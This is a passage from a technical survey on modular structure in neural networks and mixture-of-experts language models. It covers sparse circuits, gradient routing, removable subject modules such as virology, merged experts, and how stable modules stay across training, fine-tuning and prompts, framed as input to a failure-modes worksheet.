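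On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model. The rates were 1.5% for a dense counterpart of the second model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. (The abstract's range of 12–31% is higher than these strict rates.) Sparsity helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that reliably passed. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even a perfect rule would be more useful for filling in the operating mode than the function.

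### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of parameters stays the same, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They expect sparse models will probably never match the ability of the best dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes scaling and the amount of computation required as obstacles.

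*When Data Is Scarce* (2026), by contrast, reports that sparse language models matched the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times less training computation when data was limited. Its level of sparsity was chosen for efficiency, so the reduction may not carry over to models in which only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero, and finds in a small model that wider layers can make up for the lost performance.

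Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, which translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second example worked less well. The module boundary is still in the sparse model, so an FMEA worksheet for the dense model would need evidence that the translation also holds for failures.

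### Where the functions come from

These methods reliably produce boundaries between modules, but training for separation does not by itself make each module's function identifiable. In the formula and navigation networks, researchers could identify the functions because the inputs and outputs already had names. In the CIFAR-10 network, the class labels gave a rough idea of what each module did but did not specify what the ship module detects. Gao and colleagues started with a task and searched for the circuit that performs it, so they knew the circuit's overall function in advance and discovered its internal steps.

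A module in the middle of a large language model has no named inputs or outputs. Researchers would have to infer its role from its behavior, as they do for experts, although separation would make that easier. The navigation networks have 64 hidden neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 270,000 weights. The sparse transformers extend the evidence to models with up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters, but only for short circuits in simple coding tasks. In GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, training produced modules, but none had an identifiable function.

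## Experiments that tie modules to chosen tasks or domains

A developer can also decide before training what a module is for, or at least what it will learn from. This is closer to ordinary engineering, where engineers specify a valve before they build it. The methods differ in how much the developer specifies, from the behavior a module should produce to only a general rule for how the network forms its own groups.

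### Gradient routing

Training adjusts each weight according to its *gradient*, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) makes these adjustments depend on labels in the data. For instance, training on text about viruses can update only one chosen region of the network.

The training program works out gradients backwards, from the error at the output to the earliest layers. Gradient routing multiplies what flows back along each connection by a mask $\alpha$:

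$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $v$ is a neuron, the sum runs over the units $u$ that $v$ feeds, and the tildes mark routed gradients. If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training, while a mask of 0 blocks the gradient. Suppose a training example about viruses would ordinarily change a weight into one neuron by 0.02 and a weight into another by 0.03. With a mask of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, the changes are 0.02 and 0.

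The masks affect only learning. Both neurons still contribute to the network's answer, so routing controls which region of the network learns something but does not make that region self-contained.

### Modules for two behaviors

In a small game, Cloud and colleagues came closest to assigning a function to a module. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. For only some episodes, the trainers could see which one the agent reached. The network had one expert for the diamond, one for the ghost, and a gate that blended their outputs. In the episodes with a visible result, the trainers updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favor it. In all other episodes, they trained the whole network as usual.

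After training, the diamond expert alone steered the agent to diamonds. With 5% of squares visible to the trainers, it did about as well as the comparison methods did with 30% visible. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see them and to seek nearby ghosts when the trainers could not.

"Moves the agent to the diamond" is a usable function entry because the labels describe what the agent did. Failure modes such as reaching the ghost, or reaching nothing before the episode ends, follow from that function. Cloud and colleagues caution that the approach needs a network that still behaves coherently with one expert switched off, and not every network does.

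### Assigning data and assigning a function

In most experiments, the labels describe the training data rather than the behavior. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the digits from those numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16. To test the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. The table compares its errors with those for networks that saw only digits 5–9 in training.

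| Training | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, with penalties on the encoding | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, with a penalty on the encoding's size | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The network in the last row was trained without any 3s, yet it encoded them just as well as 9s, probably because the same strokes and curves make up both digits. The separation of digits depends largely on the penalties, and gradient routing did not achieve it without them. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" and accept that it takes a specific setup and heavy penalties.

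Assigning data to a module therefore differs from assigning it a function, because the module may be useful for much more than the data it learned from. An analyst who wrote "encodes digits 5–9" in the function column would have to treat a correct encoding of a 3 as an unintended function.

### Removing a chosen subject from a language model

Cloud and colleagues also used routing to make knowledge removable. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to the model, routed selected words from these stories to the added neurons, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the remaining model.

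When only some of the forest stories were labeled, the method raised the error on forest stories more than leaving the labeled ones out of training did. Cloud and colleagues explain this by *absorption*. Once labeled examples have built useful features in the marked region, those features also help with similar unlabeled examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn them again. The method also worsened performance on other stories, in proportion to how much data was routed.

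Absorption also makes a module's role broader than its label. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the running total in a 303-million-parameter model, but that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and then switched those neurons off.

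| Text | Rise in loss after removal | Rise after repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary web pages | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The repair was 32 steps of training on web pages, and the relearning used two biology examples. The figures after repair support the claim that the model lost biology in particular. But an analyst would need the figures from before the repair, because nobody retrains the network when a part fails in service. In those figures, failure of the "virology" neurons damages everything, and it damages ordinary text slightly more than biology.

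### Leakage into the rest of the network

Blocking the signal to a neuron does not stop the neuron's outgoing weights from learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap by masking the weight updates themselves. Their method has three rules:

- On labeled text about the target subject, the whole network runs, but only the marked weights learn.
- On text labeled as unrelated, the marked weights are zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
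- On unlabeled text, everything runs and everything learns.

The rule for unrelated text is valuable for separability, since it prepares the network for the loss of the module.

They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The marked region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They then left some of the Spanish unlabeled and measured how much of it the rest of the network had picked up:

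$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

In one run, the network saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the marked region was removed, it was as poor at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

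These percentages may be too low. A damaged model can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises its loss without showing that it knows less Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage figures, to keep the comparison across sizes simple. Text in both languages also trained the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and these lie outside the marked region.

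In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on biology and counted the steps until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. The retraining took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed 50. Routing added about 5% to the computation. The researchers describe the results as proof of concept, because the models are small and loss may not reflect what a model can do in practice.

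### A removable module for each restricted subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea up to 5 billion parameters. They wanted a developer to be able to offer one model with or without hazardous knowledge. Each feed-forward layer in their design, called GRAM, has a large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its output is

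$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The core is always on. There is no learned router, so labels choose the module during training and the operator chooses it afterwards.

The virology module learns from both virology and general text. It always learns from virology text, but in the model with 800 million parameters, the core and all other shared weights also learn from that text half the time. On general text, a randomly chosen module also learns a fifth of the time. Roland and colleagues do this to keep general performance stable whether a module is on or off. Because general text is much more plentiful, these settings mean that the virology module learns from roughly 800 million tokens of general text and only about 120 million tokens of virology. Its label therefore guarantees that no other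 module learns from virology text, but not that this module does only virology.

They measured performance by *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts a kind of text only as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. The table gives results for a model with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories, with a module for each of four topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning to recover them |
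|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matches the filtered models, which were trained without the removed topics. Even those models reach 0.78 on the removed topics, because a story about aliens is mostly like any other story. A module therefore adds to what the core can already do. DEMix, an earlier method, separates domains further by giving each its own expert, with no shared core. Each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data, and performance collapsed.

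On the four realistic subjects, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM stayed close to data filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that larger models lost more of a removed subject. They ran the two largest sizes only once each. When they labeled only half the data, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption. Modules worked well together, although they were never all switched on at once during training.

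Gradually turning a module's output up from zero to full strength restored performance on its subject to the normal level and left general performance unchanged, which gives the worksheet a measured effect for "degraded function". Removing a module did most of its damage on a small set of subject-specific tokens, so "supplies virology terms and facts" is a plausible function entry. None of the tests covered a module that supplies the wrong facts. Roland and colleagues say that overlapping subjects may be impossible to separate cleanly. They also do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between modules.

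### Experts trained on separate datasets

Developers can also train experts separately and then merge them, instead of routing updates inside one training run. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward layers of all three, and of the original model, as experts in a mixture-of-experts model. They averaged the attention layers, which they assumed to be less specialized.

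The merged model needed a router, so it was trained further on 80 billion tokens from all the datasets. The name "math expert" now describes only the expert's initial training, because any expert could have learned from any of the data in this later stage. A load-balancing penalty also encouraged the router to use all the experts.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains experts separately so that organizations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each owner receives a public model with 7 billion parameters and adds to every layer a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one. The owner trains only this expert and its row in the router's table, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. To merge the models, the experts and rows are stacked. The full model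 has 37 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, covering public text, news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit.

This gives the firmest guarantee of any of these methods. Because no other expert changes in response to the news data, deleting the news expert and its router row removes what the model learned from that data. An optional step that tunes the router on public texts resembling each dataset weakens the guarantee slightly. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks, which is close to the information an analyst needs for the effects columns.

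The function column is harder to fill in because the table scores complete models, each trained on a single dataset. The scores measure what a model learns from that dataset, which is not exactly what one expert does in the merged model.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Mixed reasoning tasks | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| Trained on mathematics | 53.1 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 42.6 |
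| Trained on code | 6.0 | 21.0 | 38.1 | 45.1 |
| Trained on news | 2.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 77.7 |
| Merged FlexOlmo | 48.5 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 80.7 |

Mathematics data produced most of the programming improvement that code data did, and improved reasoning more than any other dataset. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their mathematics model solved 25.0% of the problems on a programming test, compared with 12.8% for the original model and 31.7% for the code model. Some mathematics collections may also include program code. The mathematics model also scored highest on MMLU, which they suggest is because MMLU contains many mathematical subjects. A worksheet that listed only mathematics as this expert's function would omit the effects of the expert's failure on programming and reasoning.

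The merged model also depends on parts outside any single expert. All the experts share the attention layers, and the router often activates the public expert alongside the specialist. The combination of experts varies by layer.

An expert might repeat its owner's documents, a failure mode that comes directly from the data assignment. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents, with ten attempts per document. With the mathematics expert included, the model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. The public model, which had not seen any of them, reproduced 0.1%, probably because some texts are easy to predict. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use training methods with formal privacy guarantees.

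### Expert pools for whole documents

Subject labels are expensive and sometimes arbitrary. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses only document boundaries instead. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them share a limited pool of experts, while other documents can use different pools.

For a document with $T$ tokens, the router first computes a probability $p_t(i)$ for every expert $i$ at every token $t$. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest average:

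$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Each token then chooses its active experts from the pool, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one:

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \text{ for } i \text{ in } \mathcal{D}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a document has two tokens, a layer has four experts, the pool size is two and each token uses one expert.

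| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

The pool is experts 1 and 2. An ordinary router would send token 2 to expert 4, but EMO sends it to expert 2, with a weight of 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78.

Load balancing initially conflicted with this rule. Developers usually calculate the penalty for uneven use of experts over the few documents that one processor handles at a time. That spreads each document's tokens over many experts, which the pool is supposed to prevent, and training became unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore combined the usage counts from all the processors, so that use could be even across many documents while each document used only some of the experts.

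With a fixed pool size $d$, the model worked well only with subsets of that size, so they drew $d$ at random for each document, from 8 up to all 127 routed experts. The average pool therefore holds about half of the experts, which makes the constraint weak for many documents.

### What EMO keeps when most experts are gone

The main model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts process each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared it with a standard model with the same architecture and training data.

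| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

They describe the two as matched. EMO is slightly ahead on MMLU and slightly behind on everything else, by about two points on the generation tests and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

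The difference appears when most experts are removed. For each subject, the researchers ranked the experts by average routing probability on a few sample questions and kept only the top ones in each layer. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10. Keeping 12.5% lowered them by about 3 and 15 points, respectively. A 15-point drop on MMLU would leave the standard model barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

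| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Standard model converted late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The last column shows results for a standard model trained with the pool rule only for a final 50 billion tokens. It held up less well than EMO but much better than an unconverted model, so developers might be able to add some modularity to models they already have.

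These averages leave out the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which covers miscellaneous subjects. In an earlier version of EMO, trained on 130 billion tokens, small subsets did worse on that category than small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min see this as evidence that the groups hold localized abilities. That interpretation seems reasonable, but it also means that a "biology" subset may fail when a user asks about something else.

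To see what the groups have in common, the researchers also clustered tokens from 12,000 documents by how the router treated them and had an AI model describe each cluster. The standard model's clusters were categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. One EMO cluster contained only the first tokens of documents, a specialization that nobody had assigned and no subject label would have revealed.

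### Boundaries that depend on the question

EMO's training rule guarantees that tokens in one document share a pool of experts, but a pool may cover several subjects and two pools may have experts in common. A biology module is defined only once someone has chosen sample questions and the number of experts to keep. One sample question with worked examples was often enough, but the choice of samples affected the results. On GSM8K, smaller samples gave better subsets of experts. An analyst would have to record the exact list of experts as the item, because "the biology experts" does not identify a specific set.

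The subset tests also show that the chosen experts are sufficient, not that they are necessary, so they do not establish what the full model would lose if those experts failed. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose, as a future use, switching off groups associated with gambling or adult content. Every subset they tested included the attention layers and the shared expert, where a fault would affect all subjects.

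In another experiment, a subset of 32 experts was fine-tuned alone and then put back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the subset did on its own. This suggests that a group of experts behaves differently when combined with others, so testing a module in isolation would not fully predict its performance once installed.

EMO may be more useful for detection. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a monitor could flag a mathematics question that strongly activates experts associated with creative writing. This check needs only a rough idea of each expert group's subject, but they have not measured how often a mismatch accompanies a wrong answer.

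### Routing by semantic anchors

The least specified approach changes only how the router compares tokens with experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave each expert an *anchor*, a learned list of numbers that represents a direction in the hidden state. Expert $i$'s score for a hidden state $h$ is

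$$r_i = \tau \, \frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert a_i \rVert}$$

where $a_i$ is the anchor and $\tau$ controls how strongly the router favors the best match. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Despite their name, the anchors have no meaning at first. Ternovtsii and Bilak either set them at random, at right angles to one another where possible, or copied them from the first tokens the model processed, and training then moved them. A developer could presumably start an anchor from the word "virus", but nothing in the method would keep it there during training.

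Ternovtsii and Bilak compared this router with a standard one in small models with four layers of 256 experts, using three training runs for each. The standard router predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.45 against 12.57. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. The experts were about equally specialized with either router. They conclude that specialization came from the training recipe, which included a penalty on experts that received too few or too many tokens. Between 44% and 54% of the specialization they found was syntactic, so the anchors are often not semantic in the usual sense.

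Ternovtsii and Bilak see transparency as the advantage, since anyone can trace a routing decision to a similarity score. But anyone can trace a standard router's scores to each expert's row of weights in the same way. Using the cosine removes the effect of length, which makes scores easier to compare, but someone still has to interpret the anchor's 512 numbers. They accordingly claim to explain only why a token went to an expert, not what the expert computes.

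## Whether modules persist across training, versions and contexts

Engineers return to a worksheet after incidents, tests and design changes, so each row has to keep referring to the same component. In the row for the shutdown valve, they add evidence over years, such as how often valves of this type fail to close and whether sand makes them fail more often. The failure rate $\lambda_p$ in the criticality formula would be meaningless if half of the recorded failures came from another component.

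A row can go out of date in two ways. If a technician replaces the valve with another make that also closes within ten seconds, the function persists but the item does not, and the analyst mainly has to review the causes. If someone moves the old valve to a cooling-water line, the item persists but its function changes, and the row is wrong. For a network module, the *boundary* persists if an analyst can find the same part again, and the *function* persists if that part still does the same job. An analyst can find an expert by its address however much further training changes its weights, but a cluster of neurons has no address, so finding it again depends on the clustering method.

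Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that retraining can arbitrarily change any structure inside a network. Several later studies include repeated measurements that test parts of this claim.

### Repeating the analysis on one network

A second analysis of an unchanged network should at least find the same modules. Filan and colleagues found that clustering was less stable for the ImageNet networks than for smaller ones, probably because they are larger, so they ran k-means from 100 random starting positions instead of the default ten. Extra starts make the result more repeatable, but even runs that reach the same n-cut can divide the network differently, as in the four-neuron network with equal weights.

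Standing committees, the few experts per layer that rank highly in almost every subject, are no more stable. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that OLMoE's committees kept fewer than half of their members when the model used four or six experts per token instead of eight, and fewer than 30% when it used 12 or 16. They conclude that the committee can "partially reorganize", which understates the loss of most of its members.

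This is surprising because the top-eight sets from which the committees are drawn barely differ between subjects. Part of the explanation may be the last step of the method, which keeps only experts that no other expert matches or beats on both average rank and steadiness. Suppose expert A has an average rank of 2.0 and a variance of 0.5, B has 1.5 and 2.0, and C has 3.0 and 0.6. A beats C on both measures, so the committee is A and B. If A's variance rises to 0.7, C joins. If B's average rank worsens to 2.1, B drops out. Because a committee has only one to four members, small changes like these can replace a large share of it. The number of active experts also affects what later layers receive, and the retention figures do not separate this effect from that of the selection rule.

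A router can choose different experts even when the weights are identical. Developers often generate text with one program and calculate training updates with another. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that the two programs can select different experts for the same token, which increases the difference in their outputs. Slight differences in arithmetic are enough to change the selection if two experts nearly tie. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) removes the mismatch by recording the experts that ran during generation and forcing the training program to use them. An analyst would need a similar precaution, because routing measured in a research program may not match routing in the deployed one.

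One test suggests that individual routing choices are fairly robust to noise. In a model with 500 million parameters, *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compared routing with and without the random noise used in training. The two agreed on 85–98% of tokens in each block. A module defined as a path through all six routed blocks would be less stable. If disagreements in different blocks were independent, between 38% and 89% of tokens would keep the same full path.

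### Checkpoints during pre-training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of 16,384 test tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next. In models with 80 million active parameters, the share that did was at chance level at the first checkpoint, reached 60% by the time training was 10% complete, and exceeded 95% at the end.

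*OLMoE* (2024) compares earlier checkpoints with the final one instead. For each token, it calculates

$$\frac{|\mathcal{E}^{(t)} \cap \mathcal{E}^{(T)}|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{E}^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts selected at checkpoint $t$ and $\mathcal{E}^{(T)}$ is the final set. Chance would give 12.5% for OLMoE's eight active experts. This measure also showed routing settling early, although the first layer settled more slowly than the others.

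For a worksheet, comparing each checkpoint with the final one is more useful than comparing neighboring checkpoints, because high agreement between neighbors can hide gradual drift. If a random 5% of tokens moved to new experts in each interval and none moved back, only about 60% would still have their original expert after ten intervals.

Zhou and colleagues found this kind of drift in the neurons inside experts. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to its layer's output and compared the rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also ranked whole experts by the sum of their neurons' scores.

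| Checkpoints compared | Model | Neuron ranking | Expert ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent, pre-training | OLMoE | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Adjacent, pre-training | OpenMoE | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| First and last, pre-training | OLMoE | 0.34 | – |
| First and last, pre-training | OpenMoE | 0.45 | – |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | OLMoE | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | Instella | 0.85 | 0.91 |
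| Adjacent, all of post-training | OLMoE, Instella | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

Experts look more stable than neurons partly because summing neuron importance scores hides changes that cancel out. Zhou and colleagues checked whether neurons reorganize even when routing does not. They selected pairs of adjacent checkpoints in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On new text, 209 of 240 such pairs in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. An expert can therefore keep its index and most of its routing load while different neurons inside it become important.

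That does not prove that the expert's function changed, since importance could shift between two neurons with similar roles without affecting the output. The general pattern of specialization was also stable. After 20 billion tokens of training, the top neurons for one domain overlapped far more with each other than with those for other domains, and they continued to do so even as the individual neurons changed.

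Jha and colleagues also found evidence that settled routing does not determine how important an expert is. They removed one expert at a time and measured how much the loss increased. Training on the same data 32 times instead of once made the median increase 2.3 times as large in models with 128 experts, but only 1.1 times as large in models with 16. Dropout made this increase smaller. The routers settled early in all of these models, so an analyst could not use the stability of an expert's traffic to infer how severe its loss would be.

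### Fine-tuning and later updates

Developers rarely deploy a half-trained model, so an analyst can wait until pre-training ends. The largest change in post-training came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns from example answers. This stage lowered the neuron correlation to 0.85 in Instella, a drop that the overall medians do not show. After fine-tuning, the median correlations were above 0.997 for both neurons and experts. A worksheet based on the fine-tuned model is therefore much more likely to remain accurate than one based on the base model.

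Fine-tuning can also redirect tokens to different experts. *AME-TS* (2026) tracked how often time-series forecasting models still chose the same experts as at the start of fine-tuning. Agreement fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 in a standard MoE model. It stayed high in a model trained with guidance to route by the type of pattern in the data, and largely stayed high even without that guidance during fine-tuning. The numbers may not apply to language models, but the result suggests that assigning roles to experts early can make those roles last.

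Experts can also change function while routing stays nearly the same. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, which changed routing significantly, with ExpertCondenser, which barely changed it. ExpertCondenser changed the layers' outputs more, apparently by changing the experts themselves. Monitoring only the router would detect the ordinary update but miss much of the ExpertCondenser update, which may require more changes to the function column.

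It is less clear which layers are at risk. *SAME* (2026), which trains a model on a series of tasks, reports that router drift is weak in early layers and stronger in deep ones. Its evidence is that early layers spread their load almost evenly in every task, while deep layers favor different experts for different tasks. But the load could stay even if every token changed experts. OLMoE's first layer also settles slowly, which is a reason not to assume that early layers are safe.

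An update can change how a model uses its experts even when the update's purpose is unrelated to the model's knowledge. To save memory, *MELINOE* (2026) fine-tunes models so that each text relies on a few preferred experts. The fine-tuning concentrated expert use within each text in OLMoE, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral, although different texts still used different experts. After such an update, an analyst would have to revise the operating modes of many experts.

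### Matching modules between separately trained models

Expert numbers are arbitrary labels. In the earlier four-expert example, swapping experts 1 and 2 along with their rows in the router's table would leave every output unchanged. A layer with 64 experts has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orderings, so there is no reason to expect expert 40 in one training run to match expert 40 in the next. An analyst has to match experts by what they contain or do.

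*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) proposes a two-stage method for matching experts between models from their weights. It first pairs the experts using summaries that don't depend on the order of each expert's neurons, then matches the neurons within each pair. The tests include 12-layer image models with two, four or six experts per layer, far fewer than in current language models.

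Weight matching may fail on the networks with the clearest modules. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) matched neurons between separately trained networks that were not MoE models. Matching by weights worked well for wide, fully trained networks but failed for pruned ones, even when a good match existed, which the researchers found by aligning the unpruned versions. Matching by activations usually worked better than matching by weights. Pruning made clusters more distinct in Filan and colleagues' experiments, so it could make a cluster easier to find but harder to recognize in the next version.

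*PRISM* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that roles return when a model is retrained. It trained a vision model that learns from several existing "teacher" models, starting from different random points, and matched the experts across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall one-to-one pairing. Different teachers again activated different groups of experts, most clearly in the early and middle layers, while the deepest layer was more mixed.

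The structure was not arbitrary, which counts against the strongest version of Salay and colleagues' claim. But the matching step guarantees some resemblance between runs. If two experts divide two teachers between them in every run, relabeling the experts will always produce a perfect match, even if the experts matched to the same teacher compute different things. The researchers could also use the teachers as labels when comparing runs, and ordinary language models have no such labels.

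### The same model in different contexts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by about 60 models, and ran them through the same MoE models. They compared the smallest sets of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Their abstract reports that "different models" answering the same question share only about 60% of their experts, no more than for different questions. An overlap of 60% means, for example, that two sets of 20 experts have 15 in common, out of 25 distinct experts. The "different models" are the ones that wrote the solutions, so the result is not evidence about separately trained MoE models.

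This finding therefore concerns whether modules persist across contexts. The experts used for two solutions to the same problem, written by different models, differed as much as those used for one model's solutions to two different problems. A group of experts chosen because it handled one model's solution to a geometry problem might not be the group that handles another model's solution to the same problem.

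The experts a model uses to read a request also do not predict which experts it uses to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests, such as to explain a concept in plain words and to explain it in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both requests in each pair. While answering, it still used similar experts for both requests in some pairs, but very different ones in others.

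This can make an ablation misleading. In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts alone rose by less than 10% across four topics, but it rose substantially when the text included answers. An analyst who tested only prompts would have recorded the removed experts as unimportant. The prompt-only result may be specific to models like gpt-oss, which begins its reasoning in much the same way for every request. ERNIE-4.5 did not show a comparable convergence while reading prompts.

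Instructions around a text matter too. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, left the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b unchanged and adapted them to label online comments. One method rewrote the instruction in words. The others learned lists of numbers that took the place of words at the input (prompt tuning) or fed into every attention layer (prefix tuning). They measured how expert use changed for the comment tokens, which were the same in every version:

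$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e |\tilde u_e - u_e|$$

Here $u_e$ and $\tilde u_e$ are expert $e$'s shares of the routing before and after the prompt change. If three experts go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the result is 10%. Rewriting the instruction moved only a few percent of the routing, while the learned prompts moved two to four times as much. The number of changed assignments could be higher, because tokens that swap experts don't change the shares.

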